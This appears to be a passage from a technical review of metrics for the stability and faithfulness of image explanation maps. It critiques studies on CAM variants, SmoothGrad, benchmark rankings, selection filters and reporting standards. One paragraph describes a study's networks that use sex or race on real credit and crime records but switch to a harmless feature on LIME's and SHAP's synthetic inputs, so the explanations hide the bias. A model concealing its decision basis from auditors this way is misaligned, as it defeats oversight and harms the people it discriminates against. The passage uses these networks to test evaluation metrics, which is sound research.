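Kiourti and colleagues nevertheless plot generated pictures whose logits stay within the limit. This may be because the discriminator makes every picture more like the original, or because the code differs from the printed formula. Discarding generated pictures that break the limit would guarantee that it holds in either case.

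A limit of 5 is also very loose. If one class's logit falls by 5 and another's stays the same, softmax reduces the odds of the first class against the second by a factor of 148. The same limit isn't equally strict for every network. If a well-trained network gives its top class a logit of 15 and a badly trained one gives it 4, a change of 5 is a third of the first logit but larger than the second.

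### Scoring the changed predictions

A metric can also score the pairs with changed predictions instead of discarding them. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, use both kinds of pair, much as Daroya and colleagues do in COSE. They study Grad-CAM and five relatives:

1. Cut the original picture into segments, and keep the same segments for the altered picture.
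2. Average each map over every segment, and rank the segments.
3. Compare the two rankings by rank-biased overlap (RBO).
4. Take the median RBO over pairs with an unchanged class. This is the consistency.
5. Train a simple classifier to tell from the RBO whether the class changed, and measure its AUC. This is the responsiveness.
6. Multiply consistency by responsiveness.

Rank-biased overlap looks at the share of segments that two rankings have in common among their top one, top two, top three and so on, and gives the first comparisons the most weight:

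$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d\ge1}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d}\cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{1:d}$ and $B_{1:d}$ are the top $d$ segments in each ranking. With $p=0.9$, as in the study, swapping the first and second segments lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, while swapping the 20th and 21st lowers it by less than 0.001.

Grad-CAM++ scored highest on all four networks. With ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.419, compared with 0.374 for Grad-CAM and 0.215 for EigenCAM. EigenCAM shows the dominant pattern in the network's feature maps and doesn't depend on the class.

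Multiplying the two numbers still rewards a constant map. A map that never changes has a consistency of 1, and its RBO carries no information about the class, so its AUC is 0.5, the value for guessing, and the product is also 0.5. The highest score in the study's main results is 0.481, for Grad-CAM++ on a vision transformer, so a disc in the centre of every picture would beat all six methods. Replacing the AUC with $2\times\mathrm{AUC}-1$ would fix this, because guessing would then count as zero. COSE already gives a constant map a score of zero.

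Training a classifier in the fifth step causes another problem. If a faulty method's maps change more when the class stays the same than when it changes, the classifier can learn the reversed rule, and the method still gets a high responsiveness score. Computing the AUC directly, with a low RBO always counting as a sign of a changed class, would avoid this.

The results are also inconsistent. Sarkar and colleagues describe EigenCAM's maps as almost unchanged under noise, which should give it a consistency near 1 and a score near 0.5. A score of 0.215 would then require an AUC of about 0.2, which a trained classifier could raise to about 0.8 by reversing its rule. The study doesn't report consistency and AUC separately, so readers can't tell which one explains the low score.

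EigenCAM scored 0.650 under weak Gaussian noise and 0.215 under medium noise. The study attributes the drop to responsiveness coming into play once predictions start to change. But an AUC measures how well the RBO separates changed from unchanged predictions, and doesn't depend on how many change. The scores for medium and strong noise are also identical to three decimals for every method, although the amount of noise differs.

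The weakest motion blur uses a filter one pixel wide, which leaves the image unchanged. No prediction should change, so the AUC should be undefined, yet the study reports values from 0.228 to 0.640. Its comparison of noise levels is therefore unreliable.

### When retention reverses a ranking

The consistency half of this metric, like FASS, still uses only image pairs whose predicted class stays the same. This filter makes two networks hard to compare because each network's predictions determine which pictures it is tested on. Suppose we alter 1,000 photographs and compute the stability of one explanation method on networks A and B. If B keeps its label on 300 of them and A keeps its label on those 300 and 600 more, the stability score is based on 900 photographs for A and 300 for B.

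| Photographs | Stability with A | Stability with B |
|---|---|---|
| All that the network retains | 0.70 (900 pairs) | 0.80 (300 pairs) |
| The 300 that both retain | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The 600 that only A retains | 0.625 | – |

B has the better average, but A is more stable on every set of photographs where the two can be compared. A's average is lower only because it includes 600 harder photographs, on which B changed its label. The third row is calculated from the other two: $(900\times0.70-300\times0.85)/600=0.625$.

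Two networks' scores can be so close that their order may depend on which pictures each network retains. In the FASS supplement, Integrated Gradients scored 0.497 on rotated ImageNet pictures with ViT-B/16, which retained 35.7 per cent of the pictures, and 0.483 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, which retained 68.3 per cent. The order would reverse if ConvNeXt-Tiny's maps were only slightly more stable on the pictures that both networks retained.

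The simplest remedy is to compare the networks only on pairs that all of them retain. Elangovan and Ting similarly kept only the X-rays that all three of their networks classified correctly. But the shared set shrinks as more networks are added. If four networks each independently retain 60 per cent of the pairs, only 13 per cent remain. In practice the overlap is probably larger, because the same pictures tend to be difficult for every network, but that also means the shared set contains mostly easy pictures. The result in the table still applies only to those 300 photographs, and nobody can say how stable B's explanations would be on the rest if B kept its label.

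Another option is to count every changed prediction as a stability of zero. A then scores $0.9\times0.70=0.63$ and B scores $0.3\times0.80=0.24$. This deliberately includes the network's robustness in the score again. It suits a hospital that wants to know how often both the diagnosis and the heatmap stay stable when the scanner changes, but not a researcher who wants to judge the explanation method.

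Selection can also make stronger noise look harmless. Suppose stability under weak noise is 0.9 on 100 easy pictures and 0.5 on 100 hard ones, an average of 0.7. Stronger noise lowers stability on the easy pictures to 0.8 and changes the model's label for all the hard ones. The filter removes the hard pictures, so the average rises to 0.8 even though no picture's explanation became more stable. Researchers could detect this by following the same pictures across noise levels and reporting when each one drops out.

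Comparisons between explanation methods on a single network are safer. The filter depends only on the network's predictions, so Grad-CAM and LIME are tested on the same pairs and neither gets an easier set. The two methods may still rank differently on the discarded pictures.

### Equal outputs from different evidence

Even with the same pictures, the same network and identical logits, the network may have used different evidence before and after a change to the image. Suppose the kingfisher logit of 8 consists of 6 from the head and 2 from the breast. A change of lighting then dims the head and brightens the breast, so the contributions become 2 and 6. The logit is still 8, so the pair passes even an output filter with $\delta=0$. But a faithful map has to change, and the cosine similarity between the correct maps (6, 2) and (2, 6) is only 0.6. The same thing happened with $\max(x_1,x_2)$,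 where hiding one input left the output at 1.

A correct explanation map can change even when the model's output does not. ResNet-50, for example, averages each feature map over all positions before its final layer. If a pattern of activity moves from the left of the image to the right, the averages and the logits for all 1,000 classes stay the same, but a correct explanation map has to follow the activity to its new position.

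Matching a hidden layer as well as the output would rule out some of these cases. Relative representation stability partly accounts for the hidden layer by dividing the change in the map by the change in that layer. However, the layer just after the averaging step doesn't reflect the movement either. An earlier layer keeps more information about position, but a stricter match requires the altered picture to be more like the original, which leaves less to test.

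An experimenter can instead check whether the evidence the model relies on has changed. In the example, covering the head lowers the logit by 6 in the original picture and by 2 in the altered one. The map for the altered picture should therefore give the head less importance, and a method whose map stays the same is wrong. These measurements can depend on what replaces the head, but using the same replacement in both pictures at least keeps that choice constant.

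## Why stability scores from different studies disagree

Two studies can test the same explanation method and reach opposite conclusions. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing gradient maps, as SmoothGrad does, cut their max-sensitivity on ImageNet photographs from 1.16 to 0.59. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues used the same measure, also on ImageNet photographs, but found that SmoothGrad was the least stable of 11 methods on a ResNet-50, with a max-sensitivity of 0.773 compared with 0.477 for the plain gradient.

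The studies prepared their maps differently. Yeh and colleagues multiplied the gradient maps by the picture and scaled them to unit length, while Kowsar and colleagues scaled every map to run from 0 to 1. Kowsar and colleagues also don't state how much noise they allowed or how many noisy copies they searched. Any of these choices could have caused the reversal, and readers can't tell which one did.

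### Three networks before and after fine-tuning

The effects of different choices are easier to separate in the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and Ting, because they varied the choices on the same images. In this position paper from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they argue that a claim of stable explanations has to name the explanation method, just as a claim of statistical significance has to name the test.

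The three networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, sorted X-rays into five groups: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The researchers trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the training data, then all layers for the next ten. They compared each X-ray's map after pass 8 with its map after pass 19, using the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. This measures stability under training, so a network could score well even if a little image noise scrambles its maps.

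| Network | LayerCAM, IoU | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, IoU | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

By IoU, the paper's main measure, ResNet50V2 ranks last with both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, while the top two networks swap places. Pearson correlation exactly reverses the IoU ranking for each method, so ResNet50V2 ranks first both times. The paper calls ResNet50V2 a universal failure, but this is only true by IoU. In this experiment, the choice of similarity measure changed the ranking more than the choice of explanation method did.

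The swap between the top two also depends on how the results are averaged. These are the IoU scores by diagnosis:

| Diagnosis | Test images | Weight | LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 317 | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 855 | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 141 | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
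| COVID-19 | 839 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 1,202 | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

In four of the five groups, all except pneumonia, the same network is ahead with both explanation methods. The overall order still reverses because InceptionV3's scores on normal and COVID-19 images fall so much with Grad-CAM++.

Tuberculosis makes up 4 per cent of the test images but carries more than half the weight in the average, because the researchers weighted rare diagnoses more heavily. Weighting every image equally shrinks InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM from 0.078 to about 0.02, and raises DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ from 0.047 to about 0.125. The gaps in the paper's significance tests almost match these, at 0.019 and 0.127, so the researchers apparently used the plain average over images for those tests. The 0.019 gap is statistically significant,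 but it is a tenth of a standard deviation, which the researchers class as negligible.

Elangovan and Ting propose that benchmarks should reward networks whose stability doesn't depend on the explanation method. With $\bar S$ for a network's average stability across methods and $\sigma^2$ for the variance between methods, the score with equal weights is

$$\text{score}=\bar S-\sigma^2$$

Whether InceptionV3 or DenseNet201 scores higher depends on how the scores are averaged. The figures in the first table give 0.706 for InceptionV3 and 0.694 for DenseNet201, but the paper reports 0.675 and 0.736, which puts DenseNet201 clearly ahead. The reported scores are almost certainly per-image averages, because calculating those from the second table gives 0.676 and 0.735.

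The paper recommends DenseNet201 where explanations matter because its two IoU scores differ by only 0.009, and suggests that its dense connections may explain the small difference. A simpler explanation is that DenseNet201 had little left to learn. According to the appendix, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.935 to 0.941 between the two stages, while InceptionV3's rose from 0.767 to 0.965. A network that learns more between stages should probably change its maps more.

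LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are also closely related, so the experiment doesn't show how the networks would rank with LIME or Integrated Gradients. The paper lists such methods and vision transformers as the next things to test.

### Objections to testing several methods

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections, one of which is that a single explanation method is enough if it suits the network and the task. They reply that there is no accepted rule for matching methods to networks, and that Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging mostly out of habit. That seems right, and their own results show that a good score with one method guarantees little about the score with another.

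A hospital might also accept unstable maps as long as the diagnoses stay accurate. The paper argues that doctors and regulators expect explanations they can trust, and that the maps changed even on X-rays that the networks classified correctly both times. The second point is less convincing because fine-tuning altered every layer, so the networks may have started using different evidence for the same diagnosis. Including only correctly classified X-rays can't rule that out.

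Others expect explanation methods to disagree because the methods define importance differently. Elangovan and Ting largely accept this and argue that if the methods measure different things, no single one can support a general claim of stability. But the same point weakens their advice to prefer networks on which the methods agree, because there is no particular reason to expect the same score from two methods that measure different things.

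Their practical requests are more convincing. They want researchers to use at least two explanation methods with different mathematical foundations, and companies that submit medical AI to regulators to name the explanation method and test again if they change it.

### Larger benchmarks

Earlier benchmarks had found similar disagreement on a larger scale. LATEC, by Klein and colleagues (2024), covered 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations. Elangovan and Ting cite it as evidence that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable. They also cite Duan and colleagues (2024), who found that the ranking of eight methods changed with the network, dataset and evaluation settings.

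Kowsar and colleagues tested their 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, with three networks: ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. They used only correctly classified pictures. On average across all datasets and six metrics, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion sensitivity on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked near the bottom on ViT-Base.

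The dataset mattered as much as the network. These are sensitivity scores for ResNet-50, where lower is more stable:

| Method | ImageNet | Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | CT scans (OrganAMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.102 | 0.853 | 0.124 |
| Plain gradient | 0.477 | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.308 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.350 | 0.307 | 0.319 | 0.342 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.575 | 0.743 | 0.387 | 0.404 |
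| Occlusion sensitivity | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.898 |

SmoothGrad is the least stable of these five methods on ImageNet and tissue slides, and the most stable on CT scans. Each dataset has its own trained ResNet-50, so both the images and the model weights differ between columns.

Occlusion sensitivity's scores of exactly 0.000 on ImageNet and on seven of the ten medical datasets are suspicious. Kowsar and colleagues attribute them to the method's deterministic sliding window, but the plain gradient is also deterministic, and it scored 0.477 on ImageNet. Noise changes the network's output at each window position at least slightly, so finding no change in the map for any of thousands of photographs suggests a fault in the calculation.

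The benchmark's main conclusion is that explanation methods differ much more in robustness than in faithfulness. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, sensitivity ranged from 0 to 0.773 and infidelity only from 0.075 to 0.090. But the study also uses the insertion test to measure faithfulness, and insertion scores ranged from 0.149 to 0.630, so the conclusion holds for infidelity but not for faithfulness in general. The metrics also have different units, so a wider range doesn't by itself mean a larger difference between methods. The infidelity of an empty map would be a useful baseline. If it were also about 0.08, the metric would barely distinguish these maps from no explanation at all.

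Combining six metrics into one average rank causes another problem, because the average apparently counts one measurement twice. As the program restores a blurred picture, one metric tracks the network's confidence and another tracks whether its label is right, but their published values are identical to three decimals for every method.

The top-ranked methods on ImageNet also differ between the main table and the supplement. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is first in the main table, with an average rank of 2.67. In the supplement, its average rank is 4.50 and guided backpropagation is first with 3.83. The supplement's average ranks do follow from its six columns of scores. On CLIP, SmoothGrad is first in the main table, while the supplement has IG-IDGI first, a variant of Integrated Gradients that filters out noise.

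Even with the main table's figures, the ranking depends on how the datasets are weighted. The plain gradient is second on ResNet-50 in the published ranking, which weights all 11 datasets equally. It drops to fourth, behind occlusion sensitivity and Grad-CAM, if the six imaging domains are weighted equally instead.

### Settings behind a familiar name

The same method name can refer to different computations. Kowsar and colleagues combined Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and recommended the combination as a stable choice for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. Their main text describes 50 integration steps for each of 25 noisy copies, but the supplement describes 25 steps for each of 5. Averaging 5 copies instead of 25 leaves five times as much variance from the random noise, which matters a great deal in a stability test.

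Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass at ReLU units, but the standard ViT-Base uses a smooth alternative to ReLU. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation's deletion and insertion scores for ViT-Base match the plain gradient's to three decimals, probably because the two methods do the same calculation on that model.

Network names can mislead in the same way. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the different rankings on ViT-Base and CLIP to training, arguing that both have the same transformer design. According to the supplement, however, the ImageNet ViT-Base divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while CLIP uses patches of 32 by 32. A Grad-CAM map therefore has 196 cells on ViT-Base and 49 on CLIP, and coarser maps tend to score differently on stability.

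For Integrated Gradients, the baseline image is another setting. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) found in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that gains others had credited to elaborate paths made by image generators came from using random noise instead of a black image as the baseline. Their best variant ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine metrics and second on the other two, so metrics don't always disagree.

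### Borrowing tests from psychology

When metrics disagree, researchers need a way to decide which to trust. Psychologists have a similar problem with anxiety questionnaires, because they can't check the scores against a person's true anxiety level. They first check whether a questionnaire is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. A questionnaire must be reliable to be valid, but it can give consistent results and still measure something other than anxiety.

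Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied this idea to localisation metrics. They built mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of the map's importance fell on the right photographs. They then treated each mosaic as a judge that ranks the explanation methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judges agree:

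$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the mosaics' rankings disagree half as much as random rankings would, alpha is 0.5.

A metric's reliability also depends on the network. One metric measures the share of positive importance that falls on the correct photographs in a mosaic. With ResNet50, its reliability (alpha) was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all ImageNet classes. With VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

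A second check tested whether the explanation methods agree about which mosaics are difficult. Most correlations between methods were below 0.8, but some came close to 1 on mosaics of two very similar dog breeds, where all the methods did badly. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to succeed independently of each other, but some of them fail together.

The same calculation would suit stability metrics, with the methods ranked on each photograph by how much their maps change under noise. An average over 5,000 photographs can hide the fact that the ranking is different on every photograph, which a low alpha would reveal. A high alpha would be less informative, because a method whose maps never change would rank first on every photograph. Fresz and colleagues point out a similar loophole in their own metrics, where a map that marks a single pixel on the right photograph gets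 a perfect score.

MetaQuantus, by Hedström and colleagues (2023), checks consistency and responsiveness together. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, describe how it works:

1. Alter the network's weights or the picture slightly. A good metric should give nearly the same scores and the same ranking of methods as before.
2. Alter them so much that the network's behaviour breaks down. Now the scores and the ranking should change.
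3. Express each of these four results as a number from 0 to 1, and average them.

A metric with results of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 would score 0.65, their average. The second step could be hard for stability metrics. For example, guided backpropagation still produces an outline of the photograph when a network's weights are random, so its stability score probably hardly changes.

### Comparing a map with its inverse

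A raw stability score, like the deletion scores that Edin and colleagues rescaled, means little without a reference. The usual reference is a random map, but a single one is noisy, and averaging over many takes time.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues use the opposite map instead. They reassign a map's values so that the most important feature gets the smallest value, the second most important gets the second smallest, and so on. The map (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). With $q$ for any quality metric on which higher is better, the Quality Gap Estimate is

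$$\mathrm{QGE}=q(E)-q(E_{\text{inv}})$$

Inverting a map flips the sign of its gap, so the gaps of all possible rankings average zero. A positive gap therefore suggests a better-than-average ranking. For deletion tests, the gap equals the area between the two removal curves, which Blücher and colleagues call the symmetric relevance gain.

To test the estimate, the researchers used two small tables, with nine and ten features, so that a computer could score every possible ranking (362,880 and 3,628,800 respectively). They checked how often the gap ordered two rankings the same way as the original metric. On the ten-feature table, it did so for 85 per cent of pairs. Reaching the same agreement with random maps required averaging over more than six of them, while the inverse needs only one extra evaluation.

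On ImageNet, the inverse also did better than a single random map. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.11 to 0.15 higher when the features were blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but at most 0.04 higher when they were single pixels. For the fidelity correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, the gain was below 0.01. Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute this small gain to the metric's instability, since its value can vary a lot between runs on the same input.

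These tests measure agreement with the original metric on one picture at a time, so the original metric automatically gets a perfect score. The gap is meant to make scores comparable across pictures, which these tests don't measure. The MetaQuantus results are more relevant. In one of two set-ups, replacing the random reference with the inverse raised the score of a deletion-type test from 0.579 to 0.801, although the scores of two localisation metrics barely changed.

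The method is less useful for stability. Eiras-Franco and colleagues say their estimate can handle robustness metrics, but they left these out of their experiments because a random map doesn't depend on the explanation method. Spearman correlation has a more basic problem, because inverting both maps reverses both rankings and leaves their correlation unchanged. The gap between the original and inverted scores is therefore always zero, whether or not the maps are stable.

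### The case against judging by sensitivity

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, question what many metrics reward in the first place. They propose three principles:

- When the input changes, a metric should not always prefer an unchanged explanation.
- When the network changes, it should not always prefer an unchanged explanation either.
- The score should not depend on how the network behaves on unrealistic inputs.

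They apply these principles to other kinds of metric, but the first principle clearly rules out max-sensitivity as a complete measure of quality, because max-sensitivity always gives its best score to an unchanged map. The second principle rules out Elangovan and Ting's comparison before and after fine-tuning for the same reason.

They mainly criticise a family of faithfulness tests that alter the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the network's output changes. They call this sensitivity too, although it concerns changes in the prediction, not in the map. Such a test will tend to favour LIME because LIME is fitted to the network's outputs for altered inputs. For any such test, one can define an explanation method that gets the best possible score by optimising that score directly. Picard and colleagues found the same kind of bias in the values used to replace features.

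Scores also depend on how much the test alters the input. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever $x_1$ is above 0 and ignores $x_2$. At the point (2, 2), slight noise leaves $x_1$ above 0, so altering either input doesn't change the answer. The test therefore gives the right explanation ($x_1$) and the wrong one ($x_2$) the same score of zero. Large noise would separate them, but it produces less realistic inputs.

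Rawal and colleagues then tested metrics on networks built to hide their bias from LIME and SHAP. These networks used sex or race to make decisions on real records about credit or crime, but switched to a harmless feature on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanations did not reveal the bias. A good metric should still give the highest score to an explanation that attributes the decision to sex or race. A test that alters the most important feature failed to do this in 3 of 10 cases, and one that alters the least important feature failed in 7.

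The paper's own metric, AXE, succeeded in all 10. For each record, AXE finds the most similar real records using only the features that the explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the network's predictions for them match its prediction for the original record, without altering any input.

AXE's weakness is that it uses nothing from the network except its predictions on the dataset. This matters for the follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026). A Rashomon set is a group of networks that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons, and the paper argues that evaluation should reveal those differences. Suppose one network recognises kingfishers by the bird and another by the river, and they agree on every photograph in the dataset. AXE then gives any explanation the same score for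 both networks. Covering the river would distinguish them, but it would also produce an unusual picture.

The follow-up doesn't test this case because it reuses the 2025 experiment, in which the deceptive networks all relied on the same protected feature for real records. Both papers also use only tabular data. A column such as income means the same thing in every record, but a given pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so AXE would need a different notion of similarity for images.

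### What a study has to report

For another study to compare its stability scores, a paper needs to give at least the following:

- The exact network and weights. The ViT-Base and CLIP networks that supposedly shared a design had different patch sizes.
- The explanation method with all its settings, and results for at least one unrelated method. The benchmark gave two different numbers of noisy copies for the same method.
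- The type and size of the change, the norm that limits it and the number of altered copies. Without these, nobody can explain why SmoothGrad was stable in one study and the least stable method in another.
- How the maps were prepared, and results for more than one similarity measure. ResNet50V2 came last by IoU and first by correlation.
- The score of unrelated maps under the same measure, because a metric can give very different maps almost the same value, as infidelity did on ImageNet.
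- Which pictures the filter kept, and how many. The chest X-ray results describe only the 72 per cent that three networks classified correctly twice.
- Results for each dataset and class, along with the averaging rule. Weighting by diagnosis or by image decided whether InceptionV3 or DenseNet201 had the better combined score.
- A faithfulness result for the same maps, naming the metric and any replacement value. Infidelity made the 11 methods look nearly equal, while insertion separated them widely.
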